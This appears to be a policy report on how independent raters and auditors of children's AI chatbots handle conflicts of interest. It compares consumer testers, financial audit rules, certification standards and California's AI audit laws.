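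Which? and Stiftung Warentest sell similar licences but separate the sellers from the testers more strictly. At Which?, an endorsements team handles the fees, and editorial staff are not involved. Which? also earns commission when readers buy through some of its links, and says this does not affect what it covers.

In Germany, a separate nonprofit called RAL has sold and monitored licences to advertise Stiftung Warentest's ratings since 2013. Under RAL's general contract terms, the *Allgemeine Vertragsbedingungen* (2020), a company can license only a result that Stiftung Warentest has already published. Before RAL took over, companies paid a €500 processing fee. Under the new system, a two-year licence cost €7,000 for print or online campaigns and €15,000 for television or cinema, according to W&V's *Warentest Siegel wird härter und teurer*. With an outside seller, testers never have to meet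 customers, but the organisation that awards the ratings still has a financial incentive if it receives some of the money.

### Who pays, and who gets a say

Consumer Reports' *Our Bylaws* (2025) also requires every director and employee to file a statement of interests each year, and employees must report any important change in between. Directors can't vote on contracts between Consumer Reports and a firm in which they have an interest. These rules would identify a tester who owned shares in LG, but they do less about LG's payments to the tester's employer.

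Doing without advertisers can be expensive, as Stiftung Warentest shows. In 2015 it earned €41 million, mostly from its magazines, books and website, and received another €5 million from the federal government, partly as compensation for staying free of advertising. The government also helped it build an endowment. The annual grants ended because the endowment reached its full size in 2023, according to Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023). An endowment protects a rater's independence better than any other gift the donor can't withdraw, because the rater never has to ask for the money again.

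Stiftung Warentest gives industry a formal voice through an advisory council that can veto planned projects but not findings. The council has six members from industry, six representing consumers and six independent experts, so industry does not have a majority.

Suppliers also join consumers and neutral experts on a committee that advises on each comparative test, according to *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*, a guide from the Federation of German Industries (BDI). AI raters could use a similar committee. OpenAI told the Youth AI Safety Institute about the three-hour delay in its parental alerts only after seeing the findings. If several AI companies had commented on the test plan together, the testers might have learned of the delay earlier, and no company would have had a private chance to explain its product's quirks.

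### Working with McDonald's for free

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, formed a joint task force with McDonald's in 1990 to reduce the chain's waste. EDF took no money from McDonald's and paid its own costs. It could keep criticising the company, and it could publish its own conclusions if the two sides disagreed. McDonald's needed EDF's consent to use the project in advertising.

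That November, McDonald's announced it would replace its polystyrene burger boxes with paper-based wrapping. The following April, the task force published a plan with 42 steps to cut waste. Local campaigners had been attacking the boxes for years, so EDF doesn't deserve all the credit. Still, the project is good evidence that a company will take detailed advice from a group it doesn't fund.

EDF's terms excluded money to address self-interest, and required consent for the company to use EDF's name. Common Sense Media's promises to the public are less specific. Its page for prospective partners, *Progress happens when everyone's at the table*, says that the organization's editorial and advocacy independence is "non-negotiable", but doesn't say whether partners pay or need approval to use its name in a campaign.

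However, EDF did not rate restaurants for the public. If it had later published a score for McDonald's packaging, it would have been reviewing its own work, even though it had refused money.

### Research that carmakers and their regulator both fund

The Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation that began work in 1980, studies the effects of air pollution. The motor industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency supply roughly equal shares of its core funding. Carmakers save money if the rules are loose, while the agency has to defend the rules it makes, so a result that pleases one funder may well annoy the other.

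The institute also divides its scientific work between two committees. One chooses and oversees the studies. The other, which had no part in that work, reviews the results and publishes a commentary alongside them. An AI rater could similarly have one group advise companies and design tests while another decides what the results mean.

The institute's best-known case tested this independence. In the 1990s, two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups disputed the findings and demanded the data, which included confidential information about the people in the studies. The institute arranged for an outside team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 it reported that the main findings held up. Carmakers had helped pay for this work, which strengthened the case for regulating them. The case shows that joint funding can survive an unwelcome result,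 though one case can't show that the funding never influences anything.

The Youth AI Safety Institute has several industry funders, but none whose interests oppose the industry's, as a regulator's would. Anthropic and OpenAI compete, so each might benefit from a harsh rating of the other, but both benefit if the standards are lenient for everyone. Bruce Reed doubts that the current American government would do this testing, so it seems unlikely to balance the industry's influence for now. Pooling the companies' money and assigning evaluators at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, would address part of the problem without a government grant.

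### Auditing the Youth AI Safety Institute's rules

The Institute publishes several good safeguards in its description of its methods, on its home page and in its launch announcement. The table lists them beside the questions those documents leave unanswered.

| Subject | Published rule | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Control of results | The Institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations | Whether Common Sense Media's leaders can overrule its testers |
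| Company cooperation | It completes an evaluation whether or not the company replies | Whether it asks rival companies the same questions |
| Review before publication | Companies see the findings and can correct facts, but can't approve or edit them | How long they get, and whether readers can see what changed |
| Advisers | The policy excludes current employees or affiliates of funders and partner organisations | What counts as a partner, and how long former employees must wait |
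| Staff | None specific to conflicts of interest | Whether people who worked on a partnership may rate that partner |
| Gifts | It names its main funders | Amounts, duration, limits and whether a funder can withdraw |
| Re-scoring | Outside specialists may help to evaluate responses | Whether anyone without a tie checks the final scores |

The rules are strongest against interference by companies, which makes them a good defence against intimidation. They do much less about self-review.

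The adviser rule, which Common Sense Media announced at the launch in May 2026, matters because advisers help set the ratings. It applies to people who work for funders and partners, so an employee of a company that the Institute rates but has no tie with would not clearly break it. The rule also covers only current ties. John Giannandrea, one of the advisers, used to lead AI work at Apple and Google, whose products the Institute has rated. A permanent ban on former executives would waste their knowledge of how AI companies work, but the Institute could say when they must withdraw from a rating.

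"Partner" is also vague. The launch announcement lists a Stanford laboratory among the Institute's partners, and another adviser, Mehran Sahami, is a Stanford professor. The Institute could specify that the rule covers companies and not universities, which is presumably what it means.

The home page, Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI*, names former US surgeon general Vivek Murthy as chair of the Institute's advisory board, and the launch announcement identified him as a director of Common Sense Media. As a director, he could help protect the testers from pressure. But directors are also responsible for an organisation that needs partners and donors, so his two roles make the separation between rating and partnership less clear.

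The lack of a published staff rule is more serious. Robbie Torney praised OpenAI's parental controls and now leads the Institute's standards and evaluations. The Institute may have had him withdraw from judging those controls or asked someone else to check the scores, but its rules require neither. The Institute also has the task of getting companies to publicly adopt its safety standards. Staff who have spent months winning a promise from a company may be reluctant to report that the company broke it, so the Institute needs a firewall within its own team as well as between itself and its parent.

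Common Sense Media's work with TikTok raises the same question. Its experts evaluate content for TikTok's separate version for children under 13, and now also for TikTok's feed of science and mathematics videos. The organization has also assessed the risks of TikTok's recommendation system. TikTok is not among the Institute's listed funders, so a parent who checked only that list would miss this tie. Common Sense Media's *Partner with us* says that partnerships and funding never influence its ratings, but outsiders can't verify this promise without knowing who does which work.

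Publishing the size of gifts should be easier. Consumer Reports' *Donors and Philanthropic Partners* groups its larger donors by amount, with a top band of $100,000 or more. The Institute could publish similar bands if it doesn't want to give exact amounts. OpenAI has itself disclosed the size of another gift for work on child safety, a $2 million commitment in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings.

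The Institute should also explain how it classifies its funders. It lists the Bezos Family Foundation, which the parents of Amazon's founder set up, as philanthropic. That label is fair, but Amazon makes AI products, so readers judging the Institute's independence would want to know whether the foundation's wealth still depends on Amazon shares.

### What would refusing partnerships cost?

The case for partnership is that a rater can gain money, access and a chance to improve products before children use them.

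Money is the easiest loss to estimate. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Common Sense Media gets only half its funding from philanthropy, so it can't simply stop working with businesses. It could charge parents instead, but at $40 a year, the Institute would need 500,000 subscribers to cover its $20 million budget. Stiftung Warentest, one of Germany's best-known institutions, has about 140,000 paid website subscriptions and sells 285,000 copies of its main magazine. A paywall would also keep families who couldn't or wouldn't pay from seeing the ratings, which are meant to warn them.

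But the Institute would have to replace only part of its budget. It already lists eight philanthropic funders, and would need to drop only the three industry-related ones. If those three supplied a quarter of the budget, for example, it would need to find $5 million a year. METR has raised far more than that without taking money from AI companies, although its donors may care more about losing control of AI than about children's chatbots. The Institute could also look to the funding of crash-test programmes, on which it models itself. In the United States, the government and car insurers pay for those tests, and insurers save money when cars are safer.

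A rater that refuses a partnership loses little access for most tests of consumer chatbots, which it can run through ordinary accounts. Without the company's help, it would find it harder to test products before release or to check how often real parents receive alerts. A company can still answer a rater's questions without funding it or campaigning with it, though it may be less willing to. METR's experience also shows that access can create pressure even without payment.

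The most serious drawback of a firewall is that raters lose influence on design, but this is also the drawback with the least evidence. Common Sense Media and OpenAI have not said which of the group's suggestions were included in the parental controls, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the controls would have been without them. The benefit is easier to see in the work for TikTok. Removing an unsuitable video from a young child's feed helps that child immediately, while parents might only learn about the problem from a rating months later.

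A rater can still influence design from outside. Consumer Reports says its test methods sometimes become part of an industry's standards, and that some companies use them to test their own products. The Institute could publish its advice on parental controls for every AI company to use. Some self-review would remain, because the rater may still favour products that follow its advice. But the rater would have no single partner to protect, and outsiders could compare the advice with the ratings.

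Some problems need private advice, for instance when a company can't reveal an unfinished feature, but the adviser doesn't have to be the rater. OpenAI consulted other advocacy groups and experts on its parental controls, and child psychiatrists or a charity that publishes no ratings could do the same work. Children lose little if an equally good adviser takes the rater's place. But because the field is so young, the rater will sometimes know something that few others do, and children would then lose more without its advice.

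## What do laws and standards require of independent assessors?

The firewalls that consumer testers use are mostly voluntary. But where an assessor's judgement has legal or commercial force, lawmakers and standards bodies have banned some assessors from judging work they helped produce.

### Bans on judging one's own work

Rule 17g-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) governs conflicts of interest at American credit-rating agencies. An agency may take money from the issuers it rates if it discloses that type of conflict and enforces written policies for managing it. Even with disclosure, it can't rate a company in which it directly owns shares, or issue a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the last financial year.

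In 2009, after the collapse of mortgage products that credit rating agencies had helped banks design, the SEC barred the agencies from assessing their own work. An agency may not rate a security if it "made recommendations" to the issuer about matters such as the security's structure or assets. An agency can still give some implicit advice by telling a bank what rating a proposed deal would get, because the bank can then adjust the deal.

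Rule 17g-5 also helps competing agencies check ratings of these products. When an issuer gives information to the agency it has hired, it must at the same time post that information on a password-protected website that other agencies can use. An equivalent rule for AI would give other evaluators the same information that a company gave its chosen evaluator.

The SEC has enforced the rule's requirement to keep rating separate from selling. It charged Morningstar's credit-rating business after finding that the firm sometimes had its analysts help win business, CFO Dive reported.

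Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The act forbids a firm that audits a listed company from selling it certain other services, including bookkeeping, asset valuation and "financial information systems design and implementation", because the firm would later have to check its own figures or systems. The firm may still sell some services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

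ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products, covers work closer to what AI raters do. A certifier must not design or make the products it certifies, or "offer or provide consultancy" to its clients. The ban covers the whole legal entity, so a certifier can't avoid it by moving the consultants to another department. Staff who have given advice on a product elsewhere must wait, often for two years, before deciding on its certification.

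Article 31 of the European Union's AI Act covers notified bodies, the organisations that governments appoint to check certain high-risk AI systems. A notified body's senior managers and assessors may not be "directly involved in the design, development, marketing or use" of high-risk AI systems, and the article names consultancy as a particular threat to their independence. A notified body must also be independent of the provider's competitors. A rater with close ties to OpenAI would therefore have trouble assessing not only OpenAI's products but also Google's.

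### Why these rules seldom reach a charity's ratings

Each of these rules applies to assessors with a particular official or commercial role. Investors use registered agencies' ratings to meet legal requirements, listed companies must have audits, and some AI systems can't be sold in Europe without a notified body's certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 is voluntary, but certifiers must follow it to be accredited. Common Sense Media doesn't need a licence to call a chatbot dangerous, and companies can sell chatbots without its approval.

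In the United States, the First Amendment would make it hard to extend such bans to ordinary ratings. The loudspeaker maker Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a review that said the sound of individual instruments tended to wander about the room. A trial judge found the statement false, but in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for the publisher because Bose hadn't clearly proved that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That protection, which also covers raters with conflicts of interest, lets a rater publish a harsh verdict without fearing a lawsuit over every honest mistake.

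A year later, in *Lowe v. SEC*, the court allowed a newsletter publisher to keep publishing even though he had lost his registration as an investment adviser after criminal convictions. It held that the law on advisers didn't cover genuine publications that gave every reader the same impersonal advice. The court was interpreting a statute and didn't settle the constitutional question. But a rating on a public website is more like that newsletter than like an audit for a client.

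Forcing charities to disclose more may also be difficult. In 1988 the court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had raised went to charities. A law requiring raters to print their corporate ties beside each rating might face the same objection, although governments have more freedom to require factual disclosures in advertising. They can also set conditions for work they require or pay for, such as an audit.

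### Review sites that a company controls

The Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials is narrower. Since October 2024, it has prohibited a business from misrepresenting that a website or organisation it "controls, owns, or operates" provides independent reviews of products that include its own. Unlike the commission's Endorsement Guides, this rule is binding, and a knowing violation can cost more than $50,000.

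If OpenAI set up and ran a ratings website and called it independent, it would probably break the rule. Funding the Youth AI Safety Institute is different, because a grant doesn't give the donor control. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition came closer to being under OpenAI's control, since OpenAI's lawyers formed it and OpenAI was its only funder. But the coalition campaigned for a law and did not review chatbots, so the rule wouldn't cover its emails either.

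### The audits in Adam's Law

The California ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed in January 2026 would have required independent audits of child-safety risks, with reports to the state attorney general. Common Sense Media did not say in its announcement who could conduct these audits, who would pay for them or which ties would disqualify an auditor.

SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, is more specific but awkward to read because it contains two versions of its audit section. Which one takes effect depends on AB 1405, a separate bill about AI auditors. AB 1405 became law a day before SB 1119, so the shorter version should apply, and most of the rules on independence should come from AB 1405.

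A company that lets children use its companion chatbot must have an audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that comes later. It needs another every two years, and an extra one before any major change that its risk assessment shows would increase the danger to children. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor can see all the documents it reasonably needs, but the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the premises.

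The text of the auditors' law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars registered auditors from several kinds of tie:

- An auditor can't take the work if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It can't "evaluate the auditor's own work", including any system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
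- It can't assign people to the audit who had significant responsibility for its subject as employees of the company in the previous 12 months.
- People working on the audit can't seek or accept a job with the company until they have finished.

The ban on self-review has no time limit, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed waiting period. The rule on jobs is weaker than in earlier drafts, which would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company they had audited. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

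AB 1405's independence standards bind only registered auditors, and auditors don't have to register until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots. A company that finished its audit in 2028 could therefore use an auditor not bound by those standards. Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but the version that should apply doesn't define independence.

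The longer version would have closed that gap. It barred financial interests between the company and the auditor, and any payment that depended on the result. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report under penalty of perjury and disclose any conflicts of interest among the people involved. None of these requirements appears in the shorter version, and AB 1405 replaces them only in part. It requires a signed report but doesn't mention perjury or require the report to list the auditor's conflicts. Payment that depended on a favourable result would probably still fail AB 1405's general test of independence.

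### Who chooses the auditor and sees the result

Under either version, the company hires and pays its own auditor. AB 1405 states that reasonable payment for an audit isn't in itself a forbidden interest, and it doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one company. Gujarat's pollution audits worked the same way before reforms introduced random assignment, a central fund and routine re-checks, none of which Adam's Law includes.

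The public will also see little of the audits. The company sends the attorney general a summary within 30 business days of receiving the report and posts a high-level summary on its website within 90 days, so parents will usually read the company's account of what its auditor found. The attorney general can obtain the report itself only "for cause", with redactions, and must keep it confidential.

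Earlier drafts would have given outsiders more information about the audits and more control over who did them. According to summaries published by CalMatters (2026), the auditor would have sent its report directly to the attorney general, who would have published a report on the audits every year. One draft, according to a California Legislature analysis, would also have let the attorney general decide who could be an auditor and set standards for auditors' independence. Another would have let approved researchers study the confidential reports.

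Forlini reported that AI companies took part in the negotiations, but the drafts don't show who asked for these changes. OpenAI (2026) listed independent audits among the provisions it supported in the final bill. Families can sue over some of the law's child-safety requirements if a violation harms a child, but only public prosecutors can enforce the audit rules.

### Could a rater with an AI funder qualify?

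These rules don't cover the Youth AI Safety Institute's ratings. AB 1405 applies only to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, whereas the Institute tests products for the public on its own initiative. It would have to register only if it also wanted to do compliance audits.

The Institute would have a hard time qualifying to audit ChatGPT, because a regulator could reasonably expect a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, combined with Common Sense Media's joint work with OpenAI, to impair the Institute's independence. The grant alone might not disqualify it, since the Foundation is legally separate from the company and the size of the grant would matter.

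The parental controls raise the self-review problem because Adam's Law requires such controls and an auditor would have to examine them. But Common Sense Media's advice on them may not amount to having "materially designed" them. The state would also need to decide whether the Institute and its parent count as the same auditor. Under ISO/IEC 17065, they would count as one if they belonged to a single legal entity.

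The Institute could more easily audit a chatbot from a company with no ties to Common Sense Media. AB 1405 requires an auditor to be independent of the company it audits but, unlike the European rule, doesn't specifically require independence from that company's competitors. The Institute could perhaps audit Google's chatbot while taking money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though Google would have grounds to complain.

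Adam's Law may also create new conflicts of interest. A company's risk assessment must describe any child-safety organisation it consulted in developing new tests. This disclosure may encourage companies to seek more of this help, because anyone who sees the assessment will know about it. An organisation that designed the tests would be a poor choice to audit whether they were good enough.

### Rules that evaluators propose for themselves

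California has also passed a law on AI evaluators more generally. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explains that a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result, and they must report changes in funding that affect their independence. No company has to hire one, but if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider whether the system had an audit that met standards identified under the law.

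This law's original sponsor had a conflict of interest. The sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The original bill would have shielded certified AI products from some lawsuits. The final law dropped that protection, so companies have less to gain from finding a lenient certifier.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, opposed even the weaker bill. It argued that auditing methods were immature and that the bill set few minimum qualifications, so the state might lend its credibility to organisations of very uneven quality. TRUSTe's history supports that concern. The group preferred that companies assess their own risks, but a company assessing itself always has a conflict of interest, while an outside assessor may not.

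Evaluators have also proposed rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, published a standard called AEF-1 in late 2025, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, calling for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

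It also grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. Stating the level would help readers distinguish a week of testing through a public account from an investigation with access to staff and internal records.

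The table compares these rules with those in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the proposal for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

| Law or proposal | Payment | Ties and earlier work | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, with Adam's Law | The company pays a reasonable fee | No auditing of one's own work; 12-month wait for some former employees | Documents reasonably needed for the audit |
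| SB 813 | Market rates, never dependent on the result | The agency considers how an organisation manages its conflicts | No right of access |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Disclosure of financial ties; urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company | Waiting periods in both directions | Models, training processes, governance records and staff, depending on the level |
| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | No rewards that depend on the outcome | No significant commercial ties | Work inside the company |

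AB 1405 has the clearest ban on co-development. The other laws and standards deal mainly with money, management and employment. A broad requirement to manage conflicts of interest might still cover unpaid advice, but only if someone recognised it as a conflict.

How to pay evaluators remains the hardest problem. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. No evaluator would then depend on pleasing one customer, but evaluators could still lose money by displeasing the whole industry, so the companies would need to give up control over who received grants. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that no single funder should be essential to an evaluator and that AI companies should hold no seats on the evaluator's board.

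Evaluators who have access to a company's systems may also need protection from that company. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), most work on access has tried to protect companies' secrets and has neglected evaluators' privacy. A company that can read an evaluator's test questions could fix those particular answers and leave the wider fault in place. Keeping the questions secret would make this harder, but Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible so that others can repeat their work. One compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions and keep the rest secret for later tests.

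The companies themselves have promised less. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims and supplement their own expertise, which leaves each company to decide when it needs an outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that governments create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up to oversee accounting firms. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research. Such organisations could get more work if auditing expands, but they would also have to answer to the new body.
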